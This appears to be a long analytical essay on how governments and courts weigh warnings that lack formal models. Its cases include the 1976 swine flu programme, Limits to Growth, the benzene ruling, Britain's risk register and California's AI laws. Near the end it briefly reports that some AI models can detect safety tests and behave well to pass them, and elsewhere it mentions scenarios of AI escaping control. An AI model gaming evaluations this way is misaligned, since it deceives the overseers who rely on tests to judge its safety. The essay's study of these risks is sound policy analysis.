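The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm. The vaccine cannot explain why there was no pandemic, because nearly four-fifths of Americans never received it and the virus did not spread among them or in any other country.

### The odds that nobody stated

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the next health secretary by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, reconstructed the decision. They found that most committee members had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, although Kilbourne thought it very likely. None of them mentioned a number at the meeting, because they regarded their odds as personal judgement rather than science.

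The chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 was smaller still. Someone who thought a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being that severe if it did, should have put the combined risk at one in 2,500. But the warning became more alarming as officials passed it on. Sencer's memorandum described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability, an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought made action politically unavoidable. That morning he told the budget director of projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", though the committee had made no such projection. His figure was double the number of American deaths in 1918, and the country's population had also doubled since then.

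Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. According to a reporter who was present, the question was serious and nobody answered it. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to work, while flu caused illness within days and could cross the country by air. An official also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

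However, only the vaccine order was urgent. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had to know within about two weeks whether to keep their egg supply going, but the decision to inject people could wait months. Sencer had combined the two decisions under one deadline.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the unstated odds mattered. Suppose that in a pandemic, vaccinating everyone in advance would save 20 more lives per million people than waiting for a second outbreak, and that the vaccine kills one person per million. People who wait avoid the vaccine's risk only if no pandemic comes. If p is the chance of a pandemic, vaccinating in advance is therefore better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21, about 5%. A member who privately thought the chance was 2% should have wanted a stockpile, while one who thought it was 20% should have wanted to vaccinate, and they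 would have discovered this disagreement if they had stated their odds.

They would also have had a reason to reconsider as the months passed without another case. Researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. But Ford had not said what would change his mind, and as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic remained possible, he had no obvious point at which to stop. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that Sencer could have prepared the vaccine but made mass vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

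Sencer and Millar still defend the decision. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The costs partly support them. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the programme would have prevented half of a similar loss, it was worth its $134 million budget at any probability above about 7%, ignoring side effects. A member who put the odds at 10% could reasonably have supported it, even though the alarm would probably turn out to be false.

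### Whether a flu model would have helped

In 2007 Justin Lessler and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the Fort Dix records and estimated that each infected recruit had passed the virus to about 1.2 others. In the simplest model, a disease that spreads at this rate eventually infects a share z of the population, where z = 1 − e^(−1.2z), which gives about 31%. But if the quarter of Americans over 50 were immune, each case would infect only 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak would die out. Recruits also live much closer together than most people do, so even without that immunity the figure for the whole country was probably lower than 1.2.

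In March 1976, a modeller could have predicted that a third of the country would fall ill or that nothing would happen, depending on assumptions nobody could check. Insisting on a model might have prevented the false alarm simply by delaying the vaccine order until it was too late, but it would have caused the same delay if the danger had been real.

Some of the scientists did later estimate probabilities, for an academic paper by Stephen Schoenbaum on the programme's costs and benefits. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, they resented having to. The paper's main finding was that vaccination would give the best value if limited to people over 25. Sencer and Millar write that experts now believe young children spread much of the flu, so this advice might have been wrong. An explicit probability and an agreed trigger would have exposed most of the plan's weaknesses without any model of the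 disease.

### The Population Bomb

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned of a much greater disaster. "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," he wrote, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He argued in prose, with some arithmetic. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years, and he did not think farmers could keep up.

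Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster. Ehrlich was right about how quickly the population was growing, but badly underestimated how much more food each field could produce. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new varieties and used more fertiliser.

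His warning did not cause this, because plant breeders had been developing the new wheat since the 1940s and Indian farmers were already growing it when the book came out. The fear of overpopulation also did harm. Ehrlich suggested ending food aid to countries he considered hopeless, and was prepared to support compulsory birth control. In 1976 the Indian government, which had worried about population growth long before Ehrlich wrote, sterilised millions of people, many under pressure or by force.

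Requiring a formal model would have ruled out Ehrlich's forecast. Asking him to lay out his argument step by step might have been enough, since a critic could then have asked why crop yields would stop rising.

### The computer model in The Limits to Growth

A second famous warning of the period did come with a model. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that, if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result would be a sudden decline in population and industry. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people, sponsored their work.

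Part of the argument needs only one equation. At the rate of use around 1970, known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years. But if use grows at a rate r each year, reserves that would last s years at constant use will last only

ln(rs + 1)/r

years. With growth of 2.6%, this is 95 years. If miners find five times as much chromium, it lasts 154 years, so the extra 1,680 years' worth of ore at the original rate buys only 59 more years.

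The computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Some of the links reinforce growth, as when factories make machines for building more factories. Others restrain it, often after a delay. Pollution, for example, may take years to damage crops, so the economy can grow well past a sustainable size before anyone feels the effects.

A simplified example shows how running short of resources can make industry shrink. Suppose the world has $300 billion of industrial equipment, which lasts 14 years, and every $3 of equipment outside mining produces $1 of goods a year. Replacing worn-out equipment costs about $21 billion a year. While ore is plentiful, mining uses 5% of the equipment, and the rest produces $95 billion of goods. If industry reinvests 30% of that, or $28.5 billion, it can replace what wears out and grow. Once the good ore is gone and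 mining uses half the equipment, output falls to $50 billion and reinvestment to $15 billion, too little to replace what wears out. In World3, food production then falls too, because farms depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery, and the death rate rises.

The researchers ran the model under different assumptions. The table gives four scenarios, in the form in which later studies compared them with data.

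| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Historical trends continue | Resources run short, and industry and population collapse |
| Doubled resources | Twice as many resources | Growth lasts longer, then pollution causes a collapse |
| Comprehensive technology | Very rapid technical progress | Growth stops and output declines, without a collapse |
| Stabilised world | People also limit births and industrial growth | Population and living standards level off |

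### Nordhaus's criticism and fifty years of data

The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known criticism, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", in 1973. He attacked an earlier, smaller model by Jay Forrester, who had developed the method at MIT. But Bardi, who has written a history of the debate, says the criticism broadly included *The Limits to Growth*. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not taken a single relationship in the model from data. Forrester had left out technical progress and the way people switch to other materials when one becomes expensive. When Nordhaus changed such assumptions, the collapse could disappear. He also accused Forrester of assuming that richer people have more children, although birth rates fall as countries become richer.

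Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the population equation. They said he had compared the effect of income with everything else held constant to figures from real countries, where food, crowding and pollution also differ. They seem to have been right about that equation, but their reply did not supply the missing data. In the RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model and concluded that its makers had overstated how suitable it was for guiding policy.

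In an interview printed in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus does credit the MIT team with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had previously understood only as an impression. Critics could change an assumption in the model and run it again, which nobody could do with *The Population Bomb*. But the model also gave the warning more authority than its inputs justified. The public received it eagerly, which Nordhaus (1992) attributes to existing worries about population and pollution and to the rise in oil prices after 1973.

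In several studies, Graham Turner compared the scenarios with what had happened and found that the standard run fitted the data best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that the two closest scenarios were comprehensive technology and the one in which pollution causes a collapse. In both, growth stops within about a decade of her study. The stabilised world fitted worst, but she notes that the differences between the scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

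A good fit is therefore much weaker evidence of a coming collapse than it sounds. All four scenarios show growth in the twentieth century and separate clearly only after about 2020. If growth so far was almost as likely in a scenario without a collapse as in one with it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and fifty years of agreement hardly change the odds. Two of the model's most important quantities, remaining resources and long-lasting pollution, are also hard to measure, as Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015).

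The main test of World3 is only now beginning, because its standard run has industrial output starting to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience, a website about environmental limits. The United Nations projected in 2024 that population would keep growing until the 2080s, but Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3 to match recent data and still got a collapse, with higher peaks that come slightly later. Adjusting a model to new data is legitimate, but if researchers move the peak each time growth continues, their forecast can never be proved wrong. In *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, eoinaldo repeats another objection, that World3 also predicts a collapse within about a century when started in 1600 or 1800. If so, the model probably leaves out whatever allowed growth to continue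 then, although that may not last for ever.

*The Limits to Growth* has not failed as Ehrlich's forecast did, because the hundred years it covers do not end until 2072. But its model did not settle whether the warning was sound. Economists and environmentalists still disagree about technology and resources, much as they would have if the MIT team had not used a model.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

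Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested the claim, often made by critics of precaution, that governments regulate many imaginary dangers. Among 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, they found four in which a government had acted to reduce a risk and later evidence had shown, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist.

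| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists had not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
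| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a disease that did much less damage than expected. The alleged false alarms included warnings about the ozone layer, which suggests that some critics were careless.

The review still does not show that false alarms are rare. The total could rise from 4 to 36 if all 32 unsettled cases involved government action and proved harmless. The definition also excludes alarms that only private people acted on. British parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine because of a false claim about autism, but governments kept recommending it, so the case does not count. The 88 cases also do not include forecasts of famine and resource shortages.

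Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers labelled some risks as real on weak evidence, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values or statistical associations as proof of cause. He thinks this may explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, concede that such judgements are partly subjective but conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. That comparison requires counting missed warnings in the same way, but the agency's earlier volume only collected cases in which people ignored a warning and suffered for it.

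### Which warnings people remember

Historians of disaster usually start with a disaster and look for people who predicted it. Suppose officials ignore 1,000 warnings and 20 of the dangers are real. A historian who studies the 20 disasters will find an ignored expert each time, but will miss the other 980 warnings because no disaster followed them. The historian may conclude that officials should have listened, although acting on all 1,000 warnings would have meant 49 mistaken responses for every correct one.

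A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. Programmers had found and corrected real faults, which partly explains why so little went wrong. But countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary.

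These false alarms matter for *Warnings* (2017), in which Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy try to work out which warnings deserve attention. They study people who predicted disasters and were ignored, including Yukinobu Okamura, who warned about the tsunami risk at Fukushima. From these cases they list signs that a warning deserves a closer look. The person giving it is typically a proven expert who relies on data and feels personally responsible for warning others, and the audience often rejects it because no similar disaster has happened before.

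The cases may show that such traits are common among people who are right, but Clarke and Eddy also need to know how common the traits are among people who are wrong. If 90% of correct warners are anxious experts with data, and so are 80% of mistaken ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125. If the second figure is 30%, the ratio is 3, and the traits are useful. Kilbourne, a leading expert who cited data and urged the country to prepare, would have scored well on these traits.

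Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst and one of the book's own examples, warned in October 2007 that the American bank Citigroup was short of capital, and she was right. In December 2010 she predicted between 50 and 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and nothing close to that happened. She had the same expertise and willingness to contradict her profession both times.

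## What courts, risk registers and legislatures require of a warning

Clarke and Eddy judge a warning partly by who gives it. Courts and governments mostly look at the evidence, and many have rules about how much they need. They usually require more evidence before restricting a dangerous activity than before preparing for a disaster or studying the risk of one.

### The US benzene decision

Manufacturers use benzene in fuels, solvents and pesticides, and workers who breathe a lot of it are more likely to get leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, cut the limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Industry groups challenged the new limit, and the US Supreme Court ruled on the case in 1980.

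Nobody disputed that benzene was dangerous at high concentrations, but there was little evidence about the danger at 10 parts per million. Researchers had found seven deaths from leukaemia among 748 workers at two plants in Ohio, where they would have expected 1.4. However, state officials had reported well over 100 parts per million at one of those plants. A study by Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with 0.2 expected, all among workers who had apparently never breathed more than 9 parts per million. But those three had probably also worked with other chemicals that may cause cancer, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene.

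OSHA did not claim to have shown that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Under its general policy on cancer-causing substances, it assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene, but OSHA said nobody could calculate precisely how many lives this would save. Companies would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on other costs in the first year, and $34 million a year after that.

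The justices rejected the limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, which is called a plurality opinion because the five did not agree on all the reasons. Stevens held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" before it regulates, and must show that such a risk is more likely than not to exist at the current limit. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal.

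The US Supreme Court plurality added that this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or come close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA had rejected an estimate of the risk. An industry witness testified that, at existing exposures, benzene would kill at most two out of about 30,000 workers every six years. That is one worker in 90,000 each year, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand and 500,000 times his one in a billion. OSHA could therefore have argued that the risk was significant even on its opponents' figures. But those figures also support the industry's case, because preventing one death every three years at $34 million a year would cost about $100 million per death, excluding equipment.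 The plurality did not decide whether OSHA had to compare costs with benefits in this way. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court held that it did not.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent joined by three others, wrote that OSHA had been honest about what it did not know, and that future research might show the risk to be considerable. In his view, the plurality had placed "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". But he was relieved that most of the justices would still let OSHA regulate a risk it could not quantify. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted against OSHA, wrote that the agency must use the best available methods of estimating a risk, but may rely on expert opinion if no known method gives a reasonable estimate.

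American law therefore did not require a formal model, but OSHA had good reason to produce one next time. It issued the same limit again in 1987, with an estimate that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. This was far above the industry witness's figure, partly because it assumed exposure at 10 parts per million, and most workers breathed much less. The better evidence took nine years to arrive, although the ruling did not cause all of the delay.

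Stevens's "more likely than not" standard could be hard to apply to a more uncertain danger. Suppose scientists think there is a 20% chance that a new chemical kills one in 100 of the workers exposed to it, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is one in 500, twice Stevens's example of a significant risk, but the chemical is probably harmless. An agency would lose if it had to show that the chemical was probably dangerous, but it could win if the court treated the one in 500 as the risk. Stevens did not say which approach is right.

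OSHA needs less evidence to investigate a risk than to limit workers' exposure. Stevens suggested that, if it set the limit at 5 parts per million, it could still require medical tests for workers exposed to less, to check its assumptions. In a later case about cottonseed oil mills, according to the US Department of Justice, the Labor Department found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits, but the medical experts all recommended health checks for the workers, partly to collect evidence about the true risk. OSHA required the checks, and a federal appeals court allowed it to.

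The availability of a simple test can also be a reason to postpone a restriction. OSHA had banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through skin. The appeals court that first heard the benzene case objected that OSHA should first have obtained the result of a simple test that would settle the question. Stevens thought the court might well be right.

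### The European ruling on antibiotics in animal feed

For decades farmers gave healthy animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that doctors would lose useful drugs. In December 1998 the European Union banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced.

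The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not supported the ban. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that Denmark had already banned virginiamycin on its own territory, and that the committee concluded the drug posed no immediate risk to public health there, where doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotic. The committee added that a full risk assessment would have to wait for "quantitative evidence" of how much resistance people acquired from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread this way, but the committee replied that it contributed nothing new.

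Pfizer sued, and in September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The court held that, under the precautionary principle, officials may act against a serious risk without conclusive evidence that it is real or of how bad the harm would be. But they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically.

To show that a risk is more than hypothetical, the authorities need a scientific assessment of how likely and how serious the harm would be. Independent and highly qualified experts must carry it out openly, using the best available data and the latest international research. If there is too little data for a full assessment, the experts must still provide enough information for the authorities to judge whether the risk exceeds what society should accept. The authorities may disagree with their scientific committee,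 but they must give reasons at a scientific level comparable to that of the committee's opinion.

The court accepted the ban on virginiamycin without a calculated probability of harm. Three studies pointed to a link between the drug in animal feed and resistance in people, and the court noted that resistance is virtually irreversible once it develops. The EU did not have to wait for further research. The scientific committee had demanded quantitative evidence, but the court refused to make that demand binding. It reasoned that scientists have the expertise to describe a risk but no democratic authority to decide how much of it people should bear. The ban was also provisional, because the EU had promised to reconsider it after further investigations.

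Pfizer had some reason to complain that the test is loose. Judges overturn the authorities' conclusions only for an obvious error, and nobody can say exactly where conjecture ends and an uncertain risk begins. In a parallel case about another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, the European Commission had not asked the scientific committee for an opinion on the drug, but the court let the Commission rely on opinions about the other banned antibiotics and on general reports about resistance.

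The test would still exclude some warnings. Bridgman's worry about the sea would probably have failed it, because he could not name the reaction he feared. The 2002 assessment of tsunami earthquakes near Fukushima would probably have passed, although the Tokyo High Court thought it too weak to require TEPCO's directors to act. OSHA's benzene limit might well have survived too, because scientists had already proved that benzene causes leukaemia at higher doses.

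### How Britain scores national risks

Preparing for a disaster usually restricts nobody, so governments can do it on weaker evidence. The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious dangers facing the country and publishes a version of it for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026.

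For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, considering its effects on seven areas, including people's welfare, essential services and the economy. They then estimate the chance of it happening within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster.

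| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

A future pandemic, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the department responsible for each danger scores it, and outside experts then challenge the score. Every danger on the scale needs a probability, but officials can choose one without a formal model. The top of each middle band is five times the bottom, so a rough judgement is often enough. A tsunami that strikes every 500 years on average has about a 1% chance of striking in the next five years. Officials could put it on such a register before anyone had agreed which fault would slip.

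Other dangers fit the scale badly. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, so the chance of an outbreak within five years is close to zero, even though now may be the time to prevent one. The lowest band includes both a one in 600 chance and a one in a billion chance, with no distinction between them. A slow change such as the loss of wildlife has no single date.

Officials can also describe the wrong scenario. In the 2017 register, the reasonable worst case for a new infectious disease other than flu was up to 100 deaths in Britain. Covid killed more than 200,000. The danger had not been left off the register for lack of a model, but the precise scenario made it look small. The register did include a flu pandemic with up to 750,000 deaths, and the official inquiry into Covid later concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

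In December 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the whole process in a report called *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Officials then looked only two years ahead for every kind of danger. The committee thought they paid too little attention to unlikely events with extreme consequences and kept too much of their work secret. It also wanted them to examine the country's vulnerabilities, since many different disasters would cut off the same electricity, water or transport.

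The government has since made several of these changes. In 2023 the Cabinet Office extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years and published more of the assessment. In 2025 the government began updating its assessments of individual risks whenever the evidence changed, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), an article from the BCI, an institute for business continuity managers. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published that July, covers 26 slower dangers that officials assess by a separate method. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, had argued that officials should also assess vulnerability to the sudden dangers in the main register, including how well existing precautions work.

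In 2023 the UK's main risk register mentioned that AI could spread harmful misinformation or make the economy less competitive, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The UK Government now includes a chapter on the effects of AI among the chronic risks, alongside climate change and the loss of wildlife. Officials responsible for sudden dangers must also consider how AI might make those dangers worse, for instance by helping criminals automate cyber attacks.

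In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in a parliamentary answer that the technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes scenarios where humans lose control of AI (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The following month Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, told Parliament that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the government's AI Security Institute was researching it (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

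Ministers have agreed to investigate the danger of a loss of control without waiting for a model of it. But a loss of control could happen suddenly, and the method for chronic risks suits slow changes better. Planners who read only the main register cannot compare the danger with a pandemic. Putting it on the same scale would allow the comparison, but officials would have to choose a probability by personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that such judgements are unreliable for unprecedented events.

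### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI from causing disasters. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyber attack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

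Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that a model's cost and size are poor guides to its danger. A small, specialised model might be just as harmful as a large one, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. It would also impose strict rules on even the simplest uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of what the systems can do and how quickly that is changing.

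Newsom's request was easier to meet than a demand for a model of how AI would kill everyone, because researchers can measure what AI systems do. His point about small models was a better argument for a broader law than for no law, although he could reasonably reply that a poorly targeted law might make a better one harder to pass.

He also sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It argued that policy should draw on predictions as well as observed harms, and that simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies all count as evidence. As an example, it said that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. That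 harm is easier to predict than harm from AI, since physicists can calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion. The group was uncertain whether the people warning of extreme risks were right, but said that doing nothing would be very harmful if they were.

The experts also recalled that tobacco and oil companies had known more about the harm their products did than they told the public. They therefore recommended more openness, testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting accidents.

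Newsom signed a law along these lines, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

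California passed SB 53 without proof that a catastrophe was likely. The law requires developers to look for the danger and tell the public what they are doing about it, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. SB 1047, the previous year's bill, would have gone further by making developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Evidence about AI had grown by the time SB 53 passed, but the bill's lighter demands probably did more to make its passage easier.

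### Where the rules require numbers

None of these rules makes a formal model a condition for listening to a warning, but most of them need a number somewhere.

| Rule | Response | What the evidence must show | Where a number comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US benzene decision | Restricting | Probably a significant risk | Officials must use a good estimate if one is available |
| *Pfizer* ruling | Restricting | A risk that experts have assessed | No fixed requirement |
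| UK risk register | Preparing | A plausible worst case with national effects | Likelihood, in a broad band |
| California's SB 53 | Investigating and disclosing | A foreseeable and material risk | The amount of harm and of computing power |

Like SB 1047, SB 53 uses the number of calculations in a model's training to determine which developers it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lawyers can check such a number easily, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. But the number is a poor measure of danger, as Newsom complained, and any threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

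Expensive restrictions in the United States must meet a stricter requirement. Since 1981 presidents have told most federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their most costly rules. An agency that cannot estimate the benefits may instead calculate how large they would need to be to justify the cost. Suppose a safety rule costs $500 million a year, and the agency values each life saved at $10 million. The rule is worth its cost if it prevents an average of 50 deaths a year. If the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people, it would have to lower the annual probability of that disaster by one in 20,000. Officials can then argue in words, without a model of the disaster, that the rule would achieve at least that much, though they still need a number for the cost.

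A flexible legal requirement can become rigid in practice when opponents are ready to sue. An agency that expects to defend a rule in court will usually want a calculation, because judges can check whether officials followed a method more easily than whether their judgement was sound. This favours dangers that scientists already know how to calculate over others that are equally serious.

### The dispute over evidence and AI policy

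Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell think AI policy risks the same bias. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they agree that governments should use evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating would delay action and lead governments to neglect some dangers altogether. AI companies control access to their systems and choose what to publish about them. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A lack of evidence for a danger may therefore partly reflect what people have studied and published.

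Casper and his colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which spent decades calling for more research before regulation. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a company that asks for more evidence while withholding what it has. It does not show that AI is dangerous, since a company with a harmless product would also ask for evidence. They mainly propose that governments regulate in order to learn, and they list 15 goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess the risks and protecting whistleblowers.

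Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), put more weight on basing rules on a scientific understanding of the risks. A rule aimed at a poorly understood danger may miss it and still burden useful work. They also care about marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what people could already do. Restricting a chatbot does little good if a criminal could find the same instructions just as quickly with a search engine. This is a sound test for misuse, but it is harder to apply to a system that escapes human control, because there is no older technology to compare it with.

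The two groups agree on many practical steps. Bommasani and his colleagues also want developers to test models before release, publish more information and let independent researchers examine their systems, and Bommasani was one of the main writers of the California report. In 2024, he and others had proposed that governments decide in advance which findings would lead to which responses. Such a plan would have helped both Ford's advisers and TEPCO. The two groups still disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is poor. Casper and his colleagues worry more about waiting too long, while Bommasani and his colleagues worry more about regulating the wrong thing.

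The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks and which safeguards work arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

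The dilemma is less severe for some responses than for others. If California's reporting rules prove unnecessary, companies will have wasted some staff time, but an unnecessary ban on new models could delay medical discoveries for years. Reporting rules also produce some of the missing evidence.

That evidence will not always be reliable, though. According to the report, tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in use, and some models can now detect tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.21, which is good evidence of safety. If the dangerous model detects the test and behaves well enough to pass 90% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.95 and a pass provides almost no evidence of safety. A government that had promised to act only when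 a test revealed a danger might then wait indefinitely.

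## How much a missing model should count

The likelihood ratio can show how far a missing formal model should lower confidence in a warning. It is the share of warnings about real dangers that lack a model, divided by the share of false warnings that lack one.

Suppose an official thinks a warning has a 5% chance of being right, and then learns that it comes without a model. The table gives the revised chance in a new field, where researchers have few models of anything, and in a mature field, where they have many. The percentages in the first two rows are invented.

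| | New field | Mature field |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers that lack a model | 80% | 10% |
| Unreal dangers that lack a model | 90% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.89 | 0.125 |
| Probability once the official knows there is no model | about 4.5% | about 0.65% |

The official multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 152 in the mature field. In the new field nearly every warning lacks a model, so the official learns very little from a missing one.

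He does learn something from the lack of a model, though, if finding one would have raised his estimate. On the same figures, finding a model would raise the probability from 5% to 9.5% in the new field and to 19% in the mature one. The probabilities after finding a model and after finding none have to average out to the 5% he started with, so finding none must lower it. People who would treat a model of AI extinction as support for their fears should therefore accept that the lack of one counts slightly against them.

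A sceptic who puts the probability of a danger at 5%, and wants to lower it below 1% only because there is no model, must believe that a model is less than about 0.19 times as likely to be missing when the danger is real as when it is not. Even if false alarms never came with a model, at least 81% of real dangers would have to come with one. That may be true of bridges, since engineers calculate the loads before anyone builds. It is hard to believe of mirror bacteria, because a model would need data about an organism nobody has made.

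A missing model is also weaker evidence of safety than a model that found no danger. The Los Alamos physicists calculated that burning air would cool. Even though the calculation might have been flawed, it was far stronger evidence than having no calculation would have been.

### Missing techniques and missing effort

The official can decide which column of the table applies by asking whether anyone had the technique to build the model. Before economists learned to model economies of scale, a theory that relied on them lacked a model whether it was true or false, so the ratio was close to 1 and the missing model was almost no evidence. Yet Krugman reports that economists came to regard Rosenstein-Rodan's argument about poor countries as nonsense, because they reasoned that firms would simply adopt modern technology if it was better.

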